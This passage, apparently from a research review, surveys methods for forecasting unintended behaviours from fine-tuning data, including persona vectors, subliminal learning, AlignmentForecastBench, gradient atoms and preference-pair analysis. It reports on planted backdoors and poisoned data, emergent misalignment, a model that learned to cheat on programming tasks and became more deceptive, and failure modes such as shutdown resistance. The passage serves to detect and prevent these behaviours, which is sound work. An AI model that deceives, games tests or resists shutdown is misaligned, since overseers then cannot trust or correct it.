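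Developers can act on a named trait in ways other than deleting data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness by altering 5 percent of a model's fine-tuning and preference data. They then tried removing the tokens that expressed the trait, adding a prompt that asked for it, steering the model towards it during training, and subtracting it from the reward. The prompt and the steering work because they already supply the trait, so the model has less need to learn it. All four remedies substantially reduced the traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse ones.

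### Scoring data before training

The OLMo 2 probe required a model that had already gone wrong, but a direction can come from an earlier model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several directions for sycophancy. The most effective one for steering came from the pre-DPO model alone and was based on pairs of replies that explicitly gave in to the user or stood firm. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the data from every training stage onto a sycophancy direction and reaches the same conclusions whether the direction comes from the finished model or the base model.

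A developer can therefore compute projection differences for a planned dataset before training on it. *Persona Vectors* used these differences to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions for different traits were already distinct in Apertus, an open model, after 1.4 percent of pretraining, although they continued to change.

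However, the same data can have different effects under different training methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA activated a misalignment persona in Qwen2.5 models across four random seeds, while full fine-tuning did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that both methods used the same insecure-code data, starting parameters and prompt format. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 percent of its original value removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the intended task. A projection computed from the data and the original model would not change with the training method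 or learning rate.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is even harder to forecast, because reading the data doesn't help. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as one model passing a trait to another through outputs unrelated in meaning to that trait. In a typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but may become more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

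Steering can partly predict when a student will pick up its teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested 16 animals in three models by extracting a direction from the teacher and adding it to a model that had not trained on the numbers. Students generally learned to prefer the animals for which this changed the model's stated preference. For four animals, steering had no effect and the students didn't pick up the preference.

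It is harder to predict how strongly a particular student will acquire the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used 102 teachers that preferred dogs. Sixty of them chose dogs more than 99 percent of the time, but their students chose dogs anywhere from 3.6 to 96.8 percent of the time. Asking those 60 teachers about dogs would therefore have revealed little about how strongly each one's student would acquire the preference.

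### Injecting the data's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the general task of predicting unintended behaviour from a dataset Data2Behavior. Their method needs neither a persona vector nor contrasting examples. They run the original model on every training example, record the activations at the last token, and average them at each layer $\ell$:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(\ell)}(z_i).$$

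They then ask the original model test questions while adding this average to its activations:

$$\tilde a^{(\ell)}(x) = a^{(\ell)}(x) + \alpha\, h^{(\ell)}.$$

If the data have a consistent but hidden effect on the model, a large enough coefficient $\alpha$ may make that effect visible in the answers. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time needed to fine-tune and test the model.

The main experiment used four datasets with hidden preferences, from which people and language models had filtered out any reference to the target. The test questions asked for the model's favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows, in percent, how often Qwen3-14B mentioned the target.

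| Target | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on comparison data without a hidden preference also made New York rare, at 0.8 percent, so the hidden preference may have had a small positive effect that the general effect of fine-tuning outweighed. Adding an average activation doesn't reproduce that general effect.

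The accurate forecasts are also less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose the coefficient without knowing the outcome, and that choice greatly affects the prediction. With an average taken from four of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 15.6 percent at $\alpha = 1$, 17.6 percent at $\alpha = 2$ and zero at $\alpha = 3$, where the model stops writing coherently. Wang and colleagues also recorded a prediction as zero if it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks.

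The safety results raise another doubt. The original model complied with 40.75 percent of a set of attack prompts. For one harmless dataset that included safety topics, adding the average at $\alpha = 2$ raised compliance to 47.25 percent, but subtracting it at the same strength raised compliance to 48 percent. If the average contained a push towards unsafe behaviour, we would expect subtraction to lower compliance. For a similar dataset without safety topics, only addition raised compliance much. The method can therefore pick up a real signal, but an increase in compliance alone does not show that it has.

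### Forecasts on models nobody has fine-tuned

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, AlignmentForecastBench. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or resistance to shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

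The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each contain subtle examples of one failure in one subject, such as invented medical statistics. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 are samples of two real fine-tuning collections, and most have flawed examples mixed in at a rate of 10 to 50 percent.

To find the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, sampling 20 answers per question. Exactly one option in each question shows the failure. The failure has "emerged" if two conditions hold. The rise in bad answers must be statistically significant across the questions, and the average rise $\Delta$ must satisfy

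$$\Delta > \mu + K\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after fine-tuning the same model on the six factual datasets. The multiplier $K$ is set for each model so that harmless data rarely pass. Without this condition, the benchmark would count some of the drift that any fine-tuning causes.

Chen and colleagues built their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets not used to build it. The test resembles the small-to-large forecasts of Khaddaj and colleagues, but with new data as well as larger models. Of the 426 test cases, 95 emerged.

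The forecaster uses four signals, all available before the model is fine-tuned on the dataset:

- The base rate, $\alpha$, is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence, $\gamma$, is a language model's rating of how consistently the data push towards this failure. It relies on a report from another language model that has searched the dataset.
- Breadth, $B$, is the dataset's highest coherence rating for any of the failure modes.
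- Susceptibility, $b$, is how often the original model already picks the bad answers.

Logistic regression combines them, with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b.$$

The forecast is 12 percent when every signal is average, and raising both coherence and breadth by one standard deviation increases it to 48 percent. Coherence and breadth are almost perfectly correlated, and leaving coherence out hardly changes the results, so the negative weight on coherence doesn't mean that coherent bad data are safer.

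The main measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best directly prompted model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
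| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Prompted models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

The base rate alone beats every directly prompted model, but only because some failures are more common than others. Among cases with the same failure mode, it can't distinguish one dataset from another and scores exactly 0.5. Adding the original model's susceptibility raises the score to 0.70, and adding the signals from reading the data raises it to about 0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression when it had the same signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

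The forecaster uses little information about the model itself, since susceptibility is the only signal that differs between models and its weight is small. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. They tested it on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples and one fixed training recipe per model, using LoRA for the open models. LoRA and full fine-tuning differ, so the forecasts may not hold for other recipes.

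### From forecasts to cleaner data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove risky examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public collection that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. A language model received the forecast and the reasons for it, then chose 244 conversations to remove. On the multiple-choice questions, the four models they tested showed less added misalignment with the filtered dataset than with the full one.

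Some of the effect of filtering may have little to do with which conversations the method removed. Training Qwen3.5-4B on the full dataset raised its rate of bad answers by an average of 2.05 percentage points, compared with 0.92 for the filtered dataset and 4.08 for a dataset with 244 conversations deleted at random. But for GPT-4.1, the increase was smaller with random deletion (0.73 points) than with filtering (1.17).

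The benefit of filtering in open-ended conversation is unclear. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model talks to the target for up to 30 turns and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full dataset and 2.91 after training on the filtered one. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for filtering to matter much. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of it with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26 percent in one model and 59 percent in another, but they measured this only with the multiple-choice questions.

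### Naming the behaviour of a backdoor

The backdoor described earlier makes a model write insecure code when a request contains an odd phrase. A developer who worries about insecure code could build a direction from pairs of secure and insecure programs and project the training responses onto it. The poisoned responses should score highly even if no test prompt contains the phrase, because the projection uses the training examples. The developer could then find the phrase by reading the highest-scoring examples. But a large dataset may contain plenty of insecure code that nobody planted, so the list of high-scoring examples could be long.

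AlignmentForecastBench would still miss the backdoor because none of its fixed questions would contain the phrase, so it would score a forecast of "no failure" as correct.

The developer also has to think of looking for insecure code. If the backdoor made the model recommend a particular company's products, neither a direction for insecure code nor any of the benchmark's 16 failure modes would describe it. Chen and colleagues suggest that breadth could serve as a general warning for failures that nobody has named. They propose to test this by withholding some failure modes while building the forecaster, but have not yet done so.

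## Can training data reveal behaviours that nobody has named?

A developer who never thinks of product recommendations won't build a direction for them. But if a model learned to recommend one company's products from poisoned fine-tuning data, the data contains those recommendations, and each one pushes the model in roughly the same direction. A method that groups training examples by their effect on the model might put the recommendations together, where someone reading through the groups could notice them. Several recent methods produce lists of candidate behaviours in this way, without a query.

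### Grouping documents by their gradients

*Gradient Atoms*, by J Rosser, starts from the same training gradients as influence functions. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 5,000 instructions with responses, covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction and writing code. The fine-tuning used LoRA and changed only 2.2 million parameters. The method has five steps:

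1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training document.
2. Correct for curvature. Express each gradient along the main directions of an approximate Hessian, and divide each entry by the square root of the curvature in that direction. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each list of numbers to length 1. Then find 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms comes close to each document's list.
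4. For each atom, take the 20 documents with the largest weights and average the cosine similarity between their original gradients. This average is the atom's coherence.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the model's parameters, apply the change, and see how the model behaves.

In symbols, step 3 looks for atoms $d_j$ and weights $\alpha_{ij}$, most of them zero, such that

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j,$$

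where $\hat g_i$ is the corrected and scaled gradient of document $i$.

The curvature correction links the method to influence functions. Before scaling, the dot product of two documents' corrected gradients is approximately $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_k$, the usual estimate of how much training on one document helps the model with the other. Training on one document therefore tends to help the model with another when both have large weights of the same sign on an atom. Khaddaj and colleagues looked for such groups of documents with datamodels, which required retraining 100,000 networks. Rosser's calculation took about 25 minutes, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

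The ridge model with nine copies of the trigger example shows why this might help with a backdoor. No single copy stood out, because the model fitted each one well. But once scaled to length 1, all nine gradients point in the same direction, along the trigger feature, while the gradients of the two ordinary examples point along the ordinary feature. Two atoms therefore describe the whole training set, one for the poisoned examples and one for the ordinary ones. However, Rosser didn't test the method on a backdoor, and a language model's gradients are far less tidy.

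### Mostly task types and formats

Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1 and only five were above 0.5. Rosser described the most coherent atoms by reading the top 20 documents for each. The five most coherent atoms were short factual answers, grammar editing, yes-or-no answers, simple arithmetic and sorting things into categories. The atoms separated documents by task type and hardly at all by subject. The closest to a surprise was replying "Please provide the input" to instructions that seemed incomplete, which appeared in two atoms.

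Rosser then used five atoms to steer the model, trying five strengths in each direction. Each atom had its own 100 test questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the behaviour, with the highest and lowest rates across all ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
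| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is good evidence that the atom captures something the model uses, since damaging a model wouldn't by itself make it write bullets. The falls to zero are weaker evidence, because the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths, and an incoherent model won't begin its answers with "yes" or "no".

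Coherence was a poor guide to which atoms had large effects. The bulleted-list atom scored just above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the atoms below that level as noise or overly broad mixtures. An investigator who ignored them all might miss something important, but checking them would mean choosing test questions, steering with hundreds of atoms and reading the results. Rosser's automatic checks tested for surface patterns, such as lines that start with a bullet, and would not have detected a change in honesty.

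### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues look for candidate behaviours in preference data before a model trains on it. They used Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through ordinary fine-tuning but not DPO. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into about 65,000 features. The main analysis works as follows:

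1. Run the model on both responses in every pair and record how often each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This produced 814 groups, each standing roughly for one concept.
3. Group the preference pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response people or models preferred. This produced 512 groups of pairs.
4. For each pair and concept, count the concept's features that are active only in the preferred response, subtract those active only in the rejected one, and divide by the number of features in the concept. Call the result the pair's lean towards the concept. It runs from −1 to 1.
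5. For each group of pairs and each concept, take the average lean inside the group and subtract the average lean outside it.

Suppose the pairs about dangerous requests have an average lean towards refusal of −0.30, and the rest of the data averages 0.02. The difference is −0.32, so DPO should make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred responses may be longer, which would make almost every concept lean towards them. Step 3 ignores the preferences to avoid a circular test. If the researchers had grouped pairs by the concepts that leaned towards the preferred responses, they would inevitably have found the same lean within each group.

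A companion analysis starts by grouping prompts by their features. It then looks within each group for an unusual difference between preferred and rejected responses. The resulting hypotheses have the form "on prompts like these, the data push the model towards responses like this". A language model described the groups, and the researchers browsed examples to decide which hypotheses were interesting.

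### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's own account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says the method accurately predicts which behaviours training will amplify or suppress, with an R² of 0.9 "against what the model actually learns". The measurement in the paper is narrower. Bhalla and colleagues took prompts from Dolci itself, sampled the model's responses before and after DPO, and measured how much more or less active each concept became. The predictions from the preference pairs accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these changes.

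The R² therefore concerns average changes in a model's features on prompts from its training dataset. It is good evidence that a developer can forecast the general direction of training from the data before paying for the training, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

The analysis that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58. This figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know about a particular kind of request. Bhalla and colleagues think it is lower partly because one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1 percent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

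### Surprises in Dolci

The analysis predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because many of its pairs reward compliance with an unsafe request over a refusal. After DPO, Llama's average rate of harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks rose from 15.7 to 21.7 percent. The rate also rose in three other models, including a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a different preference dataset, where it rose from 7.4 to 19.7 percent. Dropping the 5 percent of pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance over refusal brought Llama's rate back to 15.6 percent.

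Xiao and Aranguri had traced a similar failure in OLMo 2 by starting from examples of the misbehaviour, whereas Bhalla and colleagues predicted theirs from the data. However, most developers already test for harmful compliance, so this prediction would have helped them more by saving a training run than by telling them what to look for.

Some of the behaviours found from the prompt side are much harder to think of. In one group of pairs, the prompts were physics questions and the preferred responses praised the user's thinking. When tested on physics prompts that contained nonsense equations, the model did become more flattering. Its average score on general sycophancy tests barely changed, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the increase in flattery.

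Another group contained comic fan fiction in which a character relaxes in a pond, passes gas and kills the nearby fish with the smell. The preferred responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. Probably nobody would have thought to test for this in advance.

The table shows the results for these and two other behaviours, each tested on 100 prompts. Lower numbers are better.

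| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for nonsense physics | Rating of praise | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Pond fan fiction | Average of seven content ratings | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Number of links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Recognising a test from its description | Percentage named correctly | 8 | 25 | 23 |

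All four predictions were in the right direction. But the researchers chose these behaviours from a long list because they were striking, so the table doesn't show how often such predictions come true.

The repairs mostly failed. Removing the whole group of fan-fiction prompts, 0.3 percent of the data, left the rating at 3.91. Bhalla and colleagues then found a larger group of such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already learned the genre and that other, related pairs strengthened it during DPO. Examples that display a behaviour may therefore help a developer find it without being its main cause.

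### The planted goblins

Planting a behaviour in the training data is a natural way to test whether the method can find something unknown. Goodfire describes a test in which researchers rewrote some of the training responses to include goblins, and says the method both identified and fixed the problem.

The paper supports only the second claim. Bhalla and colleagues planted a habit of mentioning goblins, along with overconfidence and cheerfulness, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of unrelated reasoning tasks. To remove the habit, the researchers used a goblin direction built from separate examples written to show the trait. They therefore tested whether they could suppress a behaviour they already knew about. The paper doesn't report whether goblins appeared near the top of the list when nobody was looking for them.

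### Comparing a model before and after training

After training, an investigator can also compare the new model with the old one. Xiao and Aranguri did this in Goodfire's study of OLMo 2. For random prompts from real conversations and a random sample of training pairs, they computed the same differences in activations as they had for their probe. They then measured how similar each prompt's difference was to each pair's, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns.

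The groups corresponded to recognisable changes, such as new formatting and wordier greetings. Two of them contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and now answered. The training pairs associated with one of these groups rewarded compliance, but those associated with the other rewarded refusal, the opposite of how the model's behaviour changed.

This drew attention to a safety problem without anyone naming it. But the groups mixed general harmful requests with requests that included a formatting instruction, and that instruction was the distinctive part of the failure the researchers had traced separately. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the grouping alone would have led them to that failure. The method also can't show a change unless at least some of the test prompts bring it out.

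Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report that one of a model's internal features became more active at proportions of bad training data too low to produce misaligned replies. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of insecure code or bad health advice. Misaligned replies to 44 unrelated test prompts appeared once a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was zero. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activate it most are usually quotations from morally dubious characters.

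The warning came before the failed evaluations but after the fine-tuning. The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had found it by comparing GPT-4o with models that were already misaligned. The models fine-tuned on 5 percent bad data never misbehaved in the evaluation. The feature may have indicated how those models would behave on other inputs, or only how models trained on a larger share of the same bad data would behave.

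Another result supports the more useful reading. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

The researchers then repeated the first step of their search without the evaluation prompts, measuring changes only on the fine-tuning data. Of 2.1 million features, the 100 that increased most still included the toxic persona and three features for sarcastic characters. Someone reading through those 100 might well have become suspicious. The next step, checking which features cause misbehaviour, still used a known misbehaviour, and the researchers leave open how well it would work without one. They also describe their case as relatively easy, with brief, narrow fine-tuning and a conspicuous result.

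### Behaviours too rare or too widespread

Rare behaviours may not appear on any of these lists. In *Gradient Atoms*, every document's gradient has length 1, so each document adds at most 1 to the total squared error that the atoms are meant to reduce. An atom that perfectly described ten poisoned documents would lower the total by no more than 10. One that accounted for a tenth of the squared length of 150 ordinary gradients would lower it by 15, so the procedure would tend to use the atom for the ordinary documents. Small groups can still appear. For example, one of the 43 more coherent atoms had only nine documents, all involving database queries and similar technical expressions. But Rosser warns that a sample of 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours.

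Bhalla and colleagues' prompt-side analysis ignores any feature that appears in fewer than 200 examples, which would exclude a phrase planted in 150. A lower limit would let in more noise, and there are already about 417,000 combinations to compare (512 groups of pairs times 814 concepts). The researchers keep a combination only if its effect has the same sign in two halves of the data, but a combination with no real effect would pass that check about half the time. Separating real effects from noise therefore depends mostly on ranking the combinations by size of effect.

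The main analysis can also miss a behaviour because it is too common. If the preferred responses lean towards flattery by 0.1 in every group of pairs, subtracting the outside average from the inside average gives zero. This may matter in practice, because Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to a difference between response writers that was present in about half of what is apparently the same dataset. Bhalla and colleagues found little general change in sycophancy, but they used Llama and averaged over 15 different tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

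### When the situation isn't in the data

The fan-fiction prompts, the nonsense physics and a backdoor's trigger all appear in the training data. Once a method has grouped such examples, a developer can run the model on copies or variations of their prompts instead of guessing which inputs to test. Murray and colleagues think many surprising behaviours similarly reflect structure that developers unintentionally put into the data. They find this reassuring because developers can in principle fix a problem with an identifiable cause.

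Other behaviours appear in situations that the data don't contain. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may give a sinister answer to a question about ruling the world. People would probably describe a gradient atom for that data as an atom for writing code, because they describe atoms by reading the training documents. The atom's effect also varies with the input, as the effect of an influence function's parameter shift does, so a developer would have to steer the model on the right question to see the misbehaviour.

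Features from a sparse autoencoder can go further, because they take their meaning from a much wider range of text. The label "toxic persona" describes a disposition that has little to do with code. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that it took different forms. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any one model's pattern of misbehaviour. A developer who knew that the "toxic persona" feature had become active therefore could not have predicted from that alone which conversations would go wrong.

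Sometimes a person reading the training data would notice nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues, who used average activations to forecast hidden preferences, also searched their datasets by keyword and by meaning. The searches flagged nothing, even though training on one dataset led Qwen2.5-32B to name pandas 63.4 percent of the time.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes training data that record a teacher model's choices between pairs of ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", and contain no code, digits or programming terms. A model trained on thousands of these choices still learned the teacher's rule for a programming exercise, which was to count a word's different letters instead of all its letters. An investigator could group all these examples together, read every one, and still have no reason to test the model's programming.

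The relevant data may also come from an earlier stage of training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained models to show one behaviour, such as naming the owl as their favourite animal. In models that had first been through a particular round of preparatory fine-tuning, this also brought out a second behaviour that the new data didn't target. The preparatory round alone left both behaviours at or near zero, and without it, the owl data produced only the preference for owls. Someone who read only the owl data could not have told the two cases apart. A method based on gradients or activations might distinguish them, since these depend on the model as well as the data.

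*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a language model to read a dataset and predict, in its own words, what surprising change, if any, fine-tuning on it would cause. A second model then grades the prediction against the fine-tuned model's actual responses. It can give partial credit for the right pattern even when the prediction names the wrong subject area. For example, a prediction of flattery about medicine could earn partial credit if the fine-tuned model flatters people about their poetry. A developer with that prediction would know to test for flattery, but might still ask about the wrong subject.
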